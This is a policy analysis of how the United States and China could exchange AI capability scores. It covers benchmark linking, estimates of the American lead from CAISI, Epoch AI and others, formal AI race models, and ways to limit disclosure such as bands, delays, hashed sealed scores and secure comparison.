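Results also become fragile as models near a test's ceiling. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting one modelling mistake had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and changed older models' horizons less. In an exchange between states, such a correction would change the newest declarations most, and a rival might suspect that the mistake had been deliberate.

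A new test can make progress look faster or slower than it was. METR gave GPT-5 a time horizon of 138 minutes on its old tasks and Claude Opus 4.5 one of 320 minutes on its new tasks. A rival state that compared those two numbers would think the horizon had grown by a factor of 2.3. But GPT-5's horizon on the new tasks was 214 minutes, so the growth measured on those tasks was a factor of 1.5. Measured on the old tasks, it was 2.1. The change of tasks also shortened METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89.

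States can link two tests by running the same models on both, or by keeping some of the old tasks as anchors. METR did both. It re-estimated 14 of its 33 models and kept 155 of its 170 old tasks, though it revised 53 of those. No single conversion factor would work, because the horizons of five models from 2025 rose by between 7% and 55%, while those of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. METR didn't retest Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had scored 122 minutes. Judging by the other 2025 models, its new value could be from about 130 to 190 minutes.

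Retesting is therefore much better than converting, but it requires the old models. METR couldn't retest some because they were no longer publicly available. An agreement should require each state to keep the weights and testing software of its last few declared models. Open-weight models would also be useful, since both states can keep copies.

The states also have to use the old and new tests together while the old one can still distinguish between strong models. If every strong model scores 99% on the old test, its results can't be used to tell how those models should rank on the new one. The states could introduce a new test once the best model reaches 80% on the old one, and report both scores for at least two rounds.

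An index avoids a sudden switch because its operator can add benchmarks gradually, but each recalculation can reorder past models. Gemini 3 Pro was 2 points ahead of GPT-5.2 in an earlier table from Epoch AI, but GPT-5.2 is slightly ahead in the later data. Epoch AI has also adopted a new statistical method to get better-justified error ranges (Barry, 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*). States could recalculate all past declarations whenever they adopt a new version of the index, and keep the original numbers so that nobody mistakes a revision for a false declaration.

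Linking an old test to a new one fails when they measure different abilities. METR's November tasks include designing AI evaluations. Its staff rated the best models "clearly below the bar" at this a year ago and now rate newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". Running the same models on both tests can't convert a time horizon for coding into a score for that kind of judgment, so the new series would have no earlier scores for a rival to compare it with.

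## What public rankings already reveal about American and Chinese models

The value of a declaration depends on how much the rival already knows. The American and Chinese governments can learn much about each other's AI without any agreement, because companies sell or publish most of their models and many organisations rank them.

Some rankings, such as Chatbot Arena's, turn people's votes into ratings. On the usual scale, a model rated 40 points above another wins about 56% of their contests. Votes show what people like, which may have little to do with the capabilities that worry a defence ministry. Composite indices, such as Epoch AI's, combine the results of many benchmarks. Other organisations, including METR, ARC Prize and the government institutes, run fixed tests themselves. A government will usually learn most from these independent runs, because the tester controls the conditions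 and can describe them.

### Testing open and closed models

Epoch AI points out that nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight, while the leading American models are closed. This makes Chinese models much easier for a rival to study. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the American centre CAISI downloaded the model from a public website and ran it on its own servers, so the Chinese company couldn't see the questions, swap the model or cut off access.

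Anyone may do this, but the largest models need a lot of hardware. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). At eight bits per parameter, the weights alone would fill the memory of about 20 Nvidia H200 chips, which a government can easily afford.

Outsiders can test a closed model only by paying to send it questions. They get the public version with its safeguards on, and the company can read their questions and close their accounts. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models in China, so a Chinese institute would also need an intermediary abroad. CAISI, by contrast, tested three closed American models with their system-level safeguards switched off. The American government can therefore study both countries' released models more closely than the Chinese government can.

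### Estimates of the American lead

Some published estimates give the American lead as a small percentage, about 3% at the lowest. These appear in Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026), which summarises Stanford University's yearly AI Index, and in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper China Daily. CAISI (2026) estimates the lead at about eight months. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published its own assessment in *Red Lines* (2026).

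| Source | Date | What it compares | American lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stanford AI Index | April 2026 | Top models | 2.7% |
| China Daily | October 2026 | Top models | About 3% |
| Epoch AI | Data from 2023 to December 2025 | Best index scores on each day | 7 months on average (4 to 14) |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro with earlier American models | About 8 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 with earlier American models | About 6 months |
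| CNAS | June 2026 | Chinese and American AI in general | 3 to 12 months |
| Artificial Analysis | July 2026 | Kimi K3 with all other models | Third place, behind two American models |

The American lead may be growing again. In late November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind, citing export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

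The same lead can look much smaller as a percentage than in months. In Epoch AI's data, Kimi K3 scored 157.3 when it came out on 16 July, about 3% below the best American model, Claude Fable 5, at 162.5. An American model had already passed Kimi K3's level on 5 March, more than four months earlier.

The percentage means little because the zero point of Epoch AI's scale is arbitrary. Subtracting 100 from every score would turn the 3% into 8%. Stanford's 2025 report based its percentage on Arena ratings, which also have an arbitrary zero point. China Daily called its 3% the lowest on record, but Stanford had reported 2.7% six months earlier, so the two presumably used different measures.

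A model's place in a ranking doesn't show how far it is from the others. SemiAnalysis (2026) notes that Artificial Analysis gave another Z.ai model, GLM-5.3, a score of 60 in August, the same as Kimi K3. This suggests that China had at least two companies near the top, but it doesn't show how far ahead the Americans were.

### How CAISI tests Chinese models

CAISI began with DeepSeek in September 2025. It compared three of the company's models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, according to GovConExec's *NIST Review*. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that DeepSeek lagged in performance, cost, security and adoption. In November 2025, CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model so far, though still behind the leading American ones. (The centre now goes by CAISSI, presumably to match the "super intelligence"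 rebrand covered by Terrill (2026), in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*.)

The test of DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 shows best how much the choice of benchmarks matters:

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three maths contests | 96–100% | 92–95% | 96–97% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
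| FrontierScience (harder science problems) | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (visual puzzles) | 79% | 63% | 46% |

DeepSeek's V4 Pro matches Opus 4.6 on maths and science but falls well behind on the last three benchmarks, none of which appeared in DeepSeek's own report. By DeepSeek's figures, the model was about as good as American models released two months earlier. CAISI placed it level with GPT-5, which was eight months old.

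CAISI uses a version of the item response theory method that Epoch AI uses to combine the results into one rating per model. GPT-5.5 is rated 1260 and V4 Pro 800. Every 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten, so GPT-5.5's 460-point lead makes its odds about 14 times those of V4 Pro. If V4 Pro has an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time.

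The weighting is open to criticism. CAISI gives equal weight to five fields, and to each benchmark within a field. The three maths contests share a fifth of the weight, while the hacking puzzles and the visual puzzles get a fifth each. The three benchmarks on which DeepSeek did worst carry half the total weight, and a different but reasonable weighting would have made the gap smaller.

Still, CAISI's choices probably don't fully explain the eight-month gap. CAISI committed to its benchmarks before it saw the results, and the maths contests are too easy to separate strong models. Epoch AI, which uses different benchmarks and weights, also puts V4 Pro close to GPT-5, with scores of 149.2 and 150 respectively.

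CAISI also ran every model in the same simple agent software with a fixed budget, which may suit some models better than others. Its scores on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other testers'. Outsiders can't check the PortBench results because the tasks are secret. As an American agency, CAISI also has an obvious interest in an American lead.

However, the centre took several steps that favoured the Chinese models. It used DeepSeek's recommended settings and checked that it could reproduce one of the company's own results. For GLM-5.2, it used a prompt from Z.ai, because the maths scores were 5–10% lower without it. It also reported that V4 Pro was cheaper to run than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks.

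The GLM-5.2 assessment shows that a country's lag depends on the skill. Overall, the model was similar to GPT-5.2, then six months old, but in hacking it was similar to Claude Opus 4.6, then four months old. Z.ai had described the model's coding ability as between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than even Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

CAISI and its British counterpart, UK AISI, jointly tested Kimi K3's hacking ability in July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model reached, on average, step 17 of the 32-step attack on The Last Ones, while the best American models reached step 28.5. On ExploitBench, it never gained full control of the target in 41 tasks, while the best models did so in an average of 20. But it completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts, about three months after Claude Mythos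 Preview became the first model to do so. A government could call that a three-month lag, although the average results suggest a longer one.

Chinese commentators have objected to American assessments of this kind. Huxiu's *美方报告称中国先进AI系统威胁美国国家安全* (2026) is a Chinese translation of the CNAS report, with an introduction by Huxiu's editors. They say that the report doesn't represent objective facts, and that its talk of threats serves to lobby for suppressing China. They are criticizing the think tank's motives rather than CAISI's methods, but Chinese officials could easily make the same criticism of an American government test.

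### Turning a score gap into months

Epoch AI calculates the lag on a given day by taking the best Chinese model's score up to that day and finding the last date when the best American model's score was no higher. It treats scores within one point of each other as equal.

The measured lag depends heavily on release dates, so a diplomat could have quoted quite different figures in the summer of 2026. On 15 July, the best Chinese model was Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, with a score of 153.6. American models had clearly passed that level on 11 December 2025, so China was about seven months behind. Kimi K3 came out the next day and cut the lag to a little over four months. No Chinese model had beaten it by 13 August, so by then the lag had grown back to more than five months.

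The measured lag also depends on small details of the method. V4 Pro scored less than a point below GPT-5, so Epoch AI's rule counts the two as equal and measures the lag from the release of GPT-5 Pro, which came out two months after GPT-5. That puts the lag at six and a half months on V4 Pro's release day. Without the one-point allowance, it would be eight and a half months.

Errors in the scores also make the lag uncertain. Kimi K3's 90% range is 154.7 to 159.7, which corresponds to a lag of about three to five months, even if the American scores are exact.

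Another method divides the gap in points by the yearly rate of progress. For Kimi K3, this also gives four months, but the two methods can give different results. Epoch AI reports that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months and 8 points. At 14 points a year, an 8-point gap would equal about seven months.

States that want to exchange estimates of how many months one leads the other should therefore agree on the formula as well as the test, and report an average over several months instead of a single day's figure.

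### What the rankings leave out

These estimates cover only released models. If American companies keep their best models internal for longer than Chinese companies do, the real American lead is larger than the public one. The estimates also leave out military systems. In November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a report on Chinese models with an annex on Z.ai's predecessor, Zhipu, and the Chinese military's cyberspace force. Another annex is classified, so the US government presumably knows things that no ranking shows.

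Published results on dangerous abilities reveal more about hacking than about biology. Both governments can read a lot about hacking, including the British tests of OpenAI's latest models with their safeguards off. But when CAISI asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biological questions, it measured how often the model answered and in how much detail, not whether the answers were correct.

The public tests also don't fully elicit the models' capabilities. CAISI allowed one million tokens (weighted by type) for its hacking puzzles, compared with 100 million for The Last Ones. It didn't test versions of GLM-5.2 with the built-in refusals removed. American agencies can secretly test GLM-5.2 with more tokens and without refusals, and fine-tune it too, because they can get its weights. Chinese agencies can't do the same with GPT-6.2 Astra unless they steal its weights.

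### Who would learn more from a declaration

If both governments declared scores only for released models, the United States would learn almost nothing, because it can already run any test on most released Chinese models. China would learn somewhat more, because it would get scores for American models tested without safeguards and with better elicitation.

The difference grows if the declarations include internal models. Suppose the best public American model is four months ahead of the best public Chinese one, and that internal models are five months ahead of public ones at American companies but only one month ahead at Chinese companies. The real American lead is then eight months. A complete exchange would reveal five months of undisclosed American progress to China and one month of undisclosed Chinese progress to the United States.

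However, China would be less able to trust what it learned. American testers could check a declared Chinese score against their own results once the company published the model's weights. Chinese testers could not check a closed American model this way, so they would need visits or secure hardware before the extra information was very useful.

The United States could still benefit from a credible declaration that China has no secret model far ahead of its public ones. Such a declaration would matter more to American planners than another score for Kimi K3, but it would also be the hardest claim for states to verify. China would probably gain more from an equal exchange of scores, so American negotiators would have reason to ask for something extra, such as figures on Chinese chips and data centres.

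This advantage depends on Chinese companies continuing to publish their weights. Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August before its weights were public. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the Trump administration appeared to be considering rules for open models. The House Homeland Security Committee argues that Chinese companies have begun to make money from their open models' popularity, which could tempt them to keep the best ones closed. If they did, the American government would have to test Chinese models through paid access too, and a declaration from Beijing would be much more useful to it.

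## Whether disclosure speeds up rivals, and how it could be limited

If the American government declared scores for its companies' internal models, China would learn about progress it can't see today and might use that knowledge to catch up. A declared score could help a rival by showing that a result is possible, possibly hinting at how the developer got it, and changing the rival's estimate of its own position. AI companies published some sensitive figures in 2026 and withheld others, which gives some idea of what they most fear disclosing.

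### What a rival learns from a number

A developer that knows a result is possible can spend money pursuing it with less fear of wasting it. Disclosure helps rivals little in this way when they could already have predicted the score from a trend. For example, GPT-6 Astra's index score was close to Epoch AI's trend line, so rivals learned little from it about what was possible.

A sudden jump in scores is more useful to rivals. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* analyses the jump in ability with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic interviewed the people involved and attributed the jump to human research done without significant help from AI. It withheld the details of the advance as "research-sensitive", though it told outside reviewers more. Competitors could still infer from the scores that somebody had found a research advance worth months of progress, and so that it was worth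 looking for.

Hints about method come mostly from the figures published alongside a score. For example, Mowshowitz infers from OpenAI's loss figures that pretraining contributed little until late 2025 and began to improve again with GPT-5.3. A competitor that agreed would know where to put its researchers. It might also be misled if the shape of the loss curve is a measurement artefact, as the philosopher Toby Ord worries. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI used only a small amount of test text.

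Training computation may be a more valuable hint. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in early December that most Claude models released in 2026 each took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and often far fewer. These included models that advanced the frontier. A Chinese company short of chips would learn more from that sentence than from an index score, because it suggests that better methods could make up for the missing chips. (It also means that an agreement covering only models above 10²⁶ operations would have missed most of Anthropic's.)

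Companies worry about revealing their position. Pachocki published OpenAI's losses because the urgent need for shared safety measures outweighed the concern about giving competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". Anthropic revealed similar information in its reply. Within a day, 机器之心 had identified three unreleased models on Anthropic's charts, from August, September and November, and reported that the November model was markedly more capable than Claude Fable 5.2, the company's strongest public model.

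Anthropic was more guarded about its methods. It cut most of the key evidence from METR's report on the pace of Anthropic's research, and METR explains that some cuts were hard to describe without revealing what they covered. The published version still included index scores for unreleased models, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow further progress. According to Brinsa, McCandlish defended the redactions by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. He also accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

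So Anthropic let its rivals see roughly how strong its unreleased models were, but not how it had built them or what was limiting its progress. That suggests it worries more about revealing its methods than about revealing how advanced its models are. One company's choices are weak evidence, especially since good scores also attract customers. But if other developers feel the same way, they might object less to an exchange of scores than their general secrecy suggests. They would object more to sharing supporting details, such as test logs and training records, which a receiving state needs in order to believe a score.

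### A race in which the best team always wins

Two formal models cover only whether developers take more or fewer precautions once they know each other's positions. Neither includes the help that a rival gets from hints about method.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability x between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest x − s wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

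Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The number μ measures how much skill matters. When μ is large, the teams differ so much in skill that cutting corners seldom changes who wins.

Armstrong and colleagues then look for an equilibrium, in which no team would gain by changing only its own safety level. With two teams, it depends on what they know:

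- If nobody knows any team's capability, including its own, both choose s = μ / 2e.
- If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses s = x / (1 + e).
- If both capabilities are public, the leader chooses s = Δ / e, where Δ is its lead over the other team.

Safety can't exceed 1, so any higher result counts as 1. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Enmity e | Importance of skill μ | Nobody knows anything | Each knows only its own capability | Both capabilities are public |
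| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0% | 8% | 16% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 3 | 0% | 15% | 30% |

Complete ignorance is always safest, but it isn't a realistic option for companies that test their own models, so the useful comparison is between the last two columns. Openness lowers the risk in the first row, makes no difference in the third, and doubles or nearly doubles it in the other two.

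Suppose e is 1, μ is 3, and a team has a capability of 2. If it knows only its own capability, it takes full precautions, because it is probably ahead. If it then learns that its rival's capability is 1.7, it cuts its safety level to 0.3 to stay in front. Under secrecy, the winner can be careless only if both teams are weak, whereas under openness the winner is careless whenever the two are close. As μ grows, the first situation quickly becomes rare, and the second does so more slowly.

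When enmity is lower and μ is small, openness helps because a team no longer has to guess its rival's capability. A weak team that knows only its own capability takes large risks in case its rival is slightly better. If it can see that the rival is well behind, it can be more careful.

### Adding luck to the race

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the tiniest lead settles the race. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replace this with a chance of winning that grows with the lead. Two states again have performance k = x − s, and:

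chance that state 1 wins = 1 / (1 + exp(−m × (k₁ − k₂)))

Here exp is the exponential function, and m measures how decisive a lead is. A state with a lead of 0.5 wins 62% of the time if m is 1 and 95% of the time if m is 6. As m grows without limit, the race approaches the one Armstrong and colleagues described.

When m is low, a state gains little by cutting corners, so it takes more precautions. These precautions help most under openness, where the danger comes from evenly matched states trying to get slightly ahead of each other. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with e at 0.9 and μ at 1.44, openness is therefore safer than secrecy when m is below 6 and more dangerous when it is above 6.

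The difference above that point may not be large. When m is infinite, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give about 49% for both chances of disaster in this example. The choice between openness and secrecy would then hardly matter, while reducing enmity would lower both figures.

It is hard to say what m, the decisiveness of the race, is for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that governments treat a race as decisive when they feel certain how fast they can progress. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing key results. By 1942 the United States could forecast fairly well how long the work would take, and it put speed ahead of caution. In 2023, Emery-Xu and colleagues cited experts who thought human-level AI was decades away, which would point to a low m. Developers now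 forecast their next models' scores and expect AI to do much of their research, so governments probably see the race as more decisive, which weakens the case for openness in this model.

The effect of disclosure also depends on how large a gap it reveals. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a state to compete less if it learns it is far behind, and two states to race harder if they learn they are close. Bitter enemies may be an exception. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a related analysis, the weaker state holds back from using a risky technology until it catches up, provided the rivals are only moderately hostile or the weaker one isn't very capable. Emery-Xu and colleagues also cite a model by Stafford and others in which a larger gap raises the risk when enmity is high.

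The United States and China can already see from public rankings that their AI models are several months apart, so an exchange would matter mainly if it changed that estimate. If tests of internal AI models showed an American lead of eight months instead of four, both formal models suggest that the United States could be more cautious. If China had a secret AI model as capable as the best American one, both would predict a more dangerous race. Nobody can know beforehand which of these an exchange would reveal.

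Two more results from Emery-Xu and colleagues apply to AI. First, states take fewer precautions when carelessness by the loser of a race can also cause a disaster. That condition probably holds for AI, because American and Chinese companies both run powerful models before anyone has won. Second, states take more precautions when they expect a disaster to harm them more. Scores for dangerous abilities could therefore make both sides more careful if they convinced a doubtful government that the danger was real. A general index is less likely to have this effect.

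### History and an experiment

Emery-Xu and colleagues offer a historical case for each combination of secrecy and gap:

| | Small gap | Large gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Secret capabilities | South Africa's nuclear programme: low risk | Long-range missiles in the 1950s: high risk |
| Public capabilities | Space race: high risk | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty: low risk |

The missile race is the strongest example in favor of disclosure. By 1961, after the scare over the missile gap, the United States had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's four. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the Soviet Union might have prevented this race by credibly sharing its real capabilities. That is plausible, but the Soviet Union would have had to admit that it had been bluffing.

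The space race suggests the opposite. President Eisenhower had given the American satellite programme low priority, but he raised its priority after Sputnik, and the United States had a satellite in orbit four months later. South Africa fits less well. It secretly assembled a bomb in 1979 and another five by 1990 without setting off a race, but the superpowers weren't competing with it. All four cases were chosen to illustrate the theory, so they can't test it.

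*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) gives more direct evidence, though about volunteers rather than governments. The volunteers played in pairs and chose between safe and unsafe development in each round. A safe choice moved a player forward one step. An unsafe choice moved the player 1.5 steps and paid more, but added to the risk of a setback for a player who won or tied the race. Each race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after every further round.

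The predictions the researchers had registered in advance failed. Raising the maximum risk of a setback from 60% to 90% made no significant difference, and neither did a player's general willingness to take risks. In further exploratory analysis, the odds of an unsafe choice were almost twice as high if the opponent had just made one. Players who fell behind also took more risks, but this result was statistically significant in only one of the two full analyses.

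All pairs played under the same competitive rules, so the experiment doesn't compare openness with secrecy. But if governments react similarly, they may respond more strongly to a rival's carelessness than to its lead. That could give states good reason to declare their safeguards along with their test scores.

### Little evidence that scores change plans

There is no clear public case of a company or government changing its budget because a rival published a test score. The nearest example is from late 2025. Google released Gemini 3 on November 18 and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 six days later, according to SlashGear's *Is OpenAI Falling Behind In The Artificial Intelligence 'Arms Race'?*. On December 2, news outlets reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had declared a "code red". The German broadcaster DW, citing a leaked memo, reported that he told staff to concentrate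 on improving ChatGPT and delayed other products.

OpenAI changed its plans in response to products that could take its customers. Google's benchmark results were part of the news, and nobody can separate their effect from the product's. A score for a model that nobody can buy would put less commercial pressure on a rival state, but it might put more pressure on that state's defence ministry.

Published figures have also led a rival to publish its own. Kaplan wrote that he was "responding in kind" when he released Anthropic's loss curve. In late November, Mowshowitz had called on Anthropic, Google and other developers to follow OpenAI's example, and METR's Ajeya Cotra had hoped they would. States might also start an exchange with one voluntary declaration, although a government under less public pressure could take the information and not reply.

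The lack of evidence that disclosure speeds up rivals is only weakly reassuring, because companies rarely explain why they move researchers or buy chips, and a government that reacted to a score would probably keep its reaction secret. Limiting what a declaration reveals would therefore be sensible, if that can be done without making the score useless.

### Bands

States could declare a range instead of an exact score, which would obscure the gap between them. If the bands were 10 points wide, two states in the same band could be level or almost 10 points apart, which is more than eight months of progress at the recent pace. Two states in neighbouring bands could be one point apart or almost 20. With a line at 150, for example, scores of 148 and 152 would fall in different bands, while 151 and 159 would share one despite being further apart.

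Measurement error makes the line less reliable still, since a model whose true level is 149 could easily land on either side of 150.

Anthropic's public statement that AI had not yet sped up its research "by a factor of 2" gave a range rather than an exact figure. Brinsa reports that METR suggested "roughly two" would have been more informative.

Bands also hide a state's score less well over time. If a state reports every three months and its score rises by 3.5 points between reports, its first report above the 150 line shows that the score is between 150 and 153.5. At that rate of 14 points a year, it would cross the line within about nine months. The states could widen the bands to 30 points, but each band would then cover more than two years of progress.

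Reporting a score band is more useful when the band's boundary has a purpose. If two states have agreed to hold urgent talks once either passes a score of 150, each needs to know whether the other has passed it, and the exact score matters less.

### Averages and maximums

A government could also combine its companies' results and declare one national figure, so that no single company's score becomes public. Suppose each of two countries has four leading companies:

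| | Companies' best scores | Average | Maximum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Country A | 165, 145, 140, 130 | 145 | 165 |
| Country B | 147, 146, 144, 143 | 145 | 147 |

The averages are the same, but country A has a model that scores 18 points higher than any model in country B, a lead of more than a year. The average doesn't show this lead, which is what country B most needs to know about. Country A could also lower its average by including more weak models.

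The maximum reveals that lead, but not whether it depends on one company or several. If country A's other three companies also had models at 165, the maximum would be the same, but the country could lose any one company and keep its lead. The maximum also doesn't show whether the top-scoring model is public or internal, or whether it is also the country's best at hacking.

Neither figure protects companies well when there are only a few of them. If three companies average 160 and everyone knows that two of them score 158 and 155, the third must score 167. A rival could use the same subtraction to work out the score of an internal model.

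### Delay and sealed scores

A state that declares its score six months late gives away less. If its rival has reached the same level by then, the rival no longer learns from the score that anything new is possible. Since estimates put the American lead over China at roughly four to nine months, a six-month delay might be about right for an American score. A Chinese score would need less delay, because American companies have usually passed that level already.

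An old score does little to reduce a rival's fears about current capabilities, because the rival still has to guess what the state has built since the test.

Cryptography can make a delayed declaration more trustworthy by fixing the score at the start. It would work roughly like this:

1. The state tests its model and writes the score in a short file. It adds a long random number, the fingerprint of the model's weights and the fingerprint of the test logs.
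2. It runs the file through a hash function and gives the resulting code to its rival.
3. Six months later, it hands over the file. The rival runs the file through the same function and checks that the code matches.

The random number keeps the score hidden in the meantime. If scores run from 100 to 200 in steps of 0.1, there are only 1,001 possibilities, so without the random number a rival could try them all in an instant.

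Sealing a score stops a state from changing it after seeing its rival's. Two states can exchange codes first and then open both files on the same day, so neither has to reveal its score before the other. If the states had to seal a score for every model they declare, they also couldn't wait a year and then share only the results that suited them, as New START allowed with missile flight data.

A state can seal a false score as easily as a correct one, but it can't change the score later, and checks become easier with time. The developer may later release the model, which would let the rival test it. If the model is still internal, the state may be more willing to let visitors retest it once it has a better one. The state would need to keep the old weights, and the fingerprint in the file would show whether the visitors got the right ones.

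A state can also refuse to open its file. Its rival would learn that something was wrong but not what, and might already have opened its own file. The states could reduce this risk by leaving a copy of each file with a third country that both trust, if they can find one.

### Confidential exchange

The two governments could keep each other's scores secret from the public, as the United States and Russia did with telemetry. This would stop companies in other countries from learning the scores and might prevent a public panic like the one over the missile gap. It would do less to stop the rival from speeding up, because a government that learns its companies are nine months behind has a strong reason to tell them, and inspectors could not prove that it had done so.

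A confidential exchange would protect the most information if officials received only the score and a separate group of testers saw the supporting evidence. In METR's similar work at Anthropic, readers had to rely on METR's judgment more than METR thought ideal. A rival government would find such reliance much harder to accept than most of METR's readers did.

METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had used its power to redact and whether any finding depended heavily on the redacted material. The same right could still help in an exchange between states. If testers had it, a government could withhold details but couldn't hide that it had done so.

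### Finding out who is ahead without revealing the scores

Two states could use cryptography to compare test scores without revealing them to each other. In 1982, the computer scientist Andrew Yao asked how two millionaires could find out who was richer without either revealing their wealth, and cryptographers have since built practical methods for such comparisons.

Suppose country A prepares 100 locked boxes, numbered 101 to 200. Its score is 152, so it puts a "yes" card in every box up to 152 and a "no" card in the rest. Country B, whose score is 148, goes into the room alone, opens box 148 and finds "yes". It learns that country A's score is at least 148, but not what the score is. Country A doesn't know which box country B opened, so it doesn't learn country B's score. Cryptography replaces the room and ensures that country B can open only one box.

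Country B could cheat by opening a box that doesn't match its own score. If it opened box 150 in the first exchange and a different box in each later one, it could find country A's exact score in about seven comparisons, as long as that score stayed the same. The states should therefore limit how often they compare. They could also tie the comparison to their sealed files, so that each state has to enter the number it has already fixed.

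Learning only which state is ahead might not be worthwhile, because the state that is behind may assume the worst about the gap and race harder. The states could instead check whether the gap is larger than 10 points. A "yes" might reassure the leader, but a "no" would show that the two are close, which is dangerous in both race models when a lead is decisive. Announcing only a "yes" wouldn't help, because each side would take silence as a "no".

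A better use would be to check whether either state has passed an agreed level, such as one that triggers urgent talks. The talks would begin if either had passed it, and otherwise both states would learn only that neither had.

All of these methods calculate correctly from the numbers the states enter, even if those numbers are false. If the agreed level is 165 and a state with a model at 170 enters 155, the result will be "neither has passed", and it will look exactly like an honest result.
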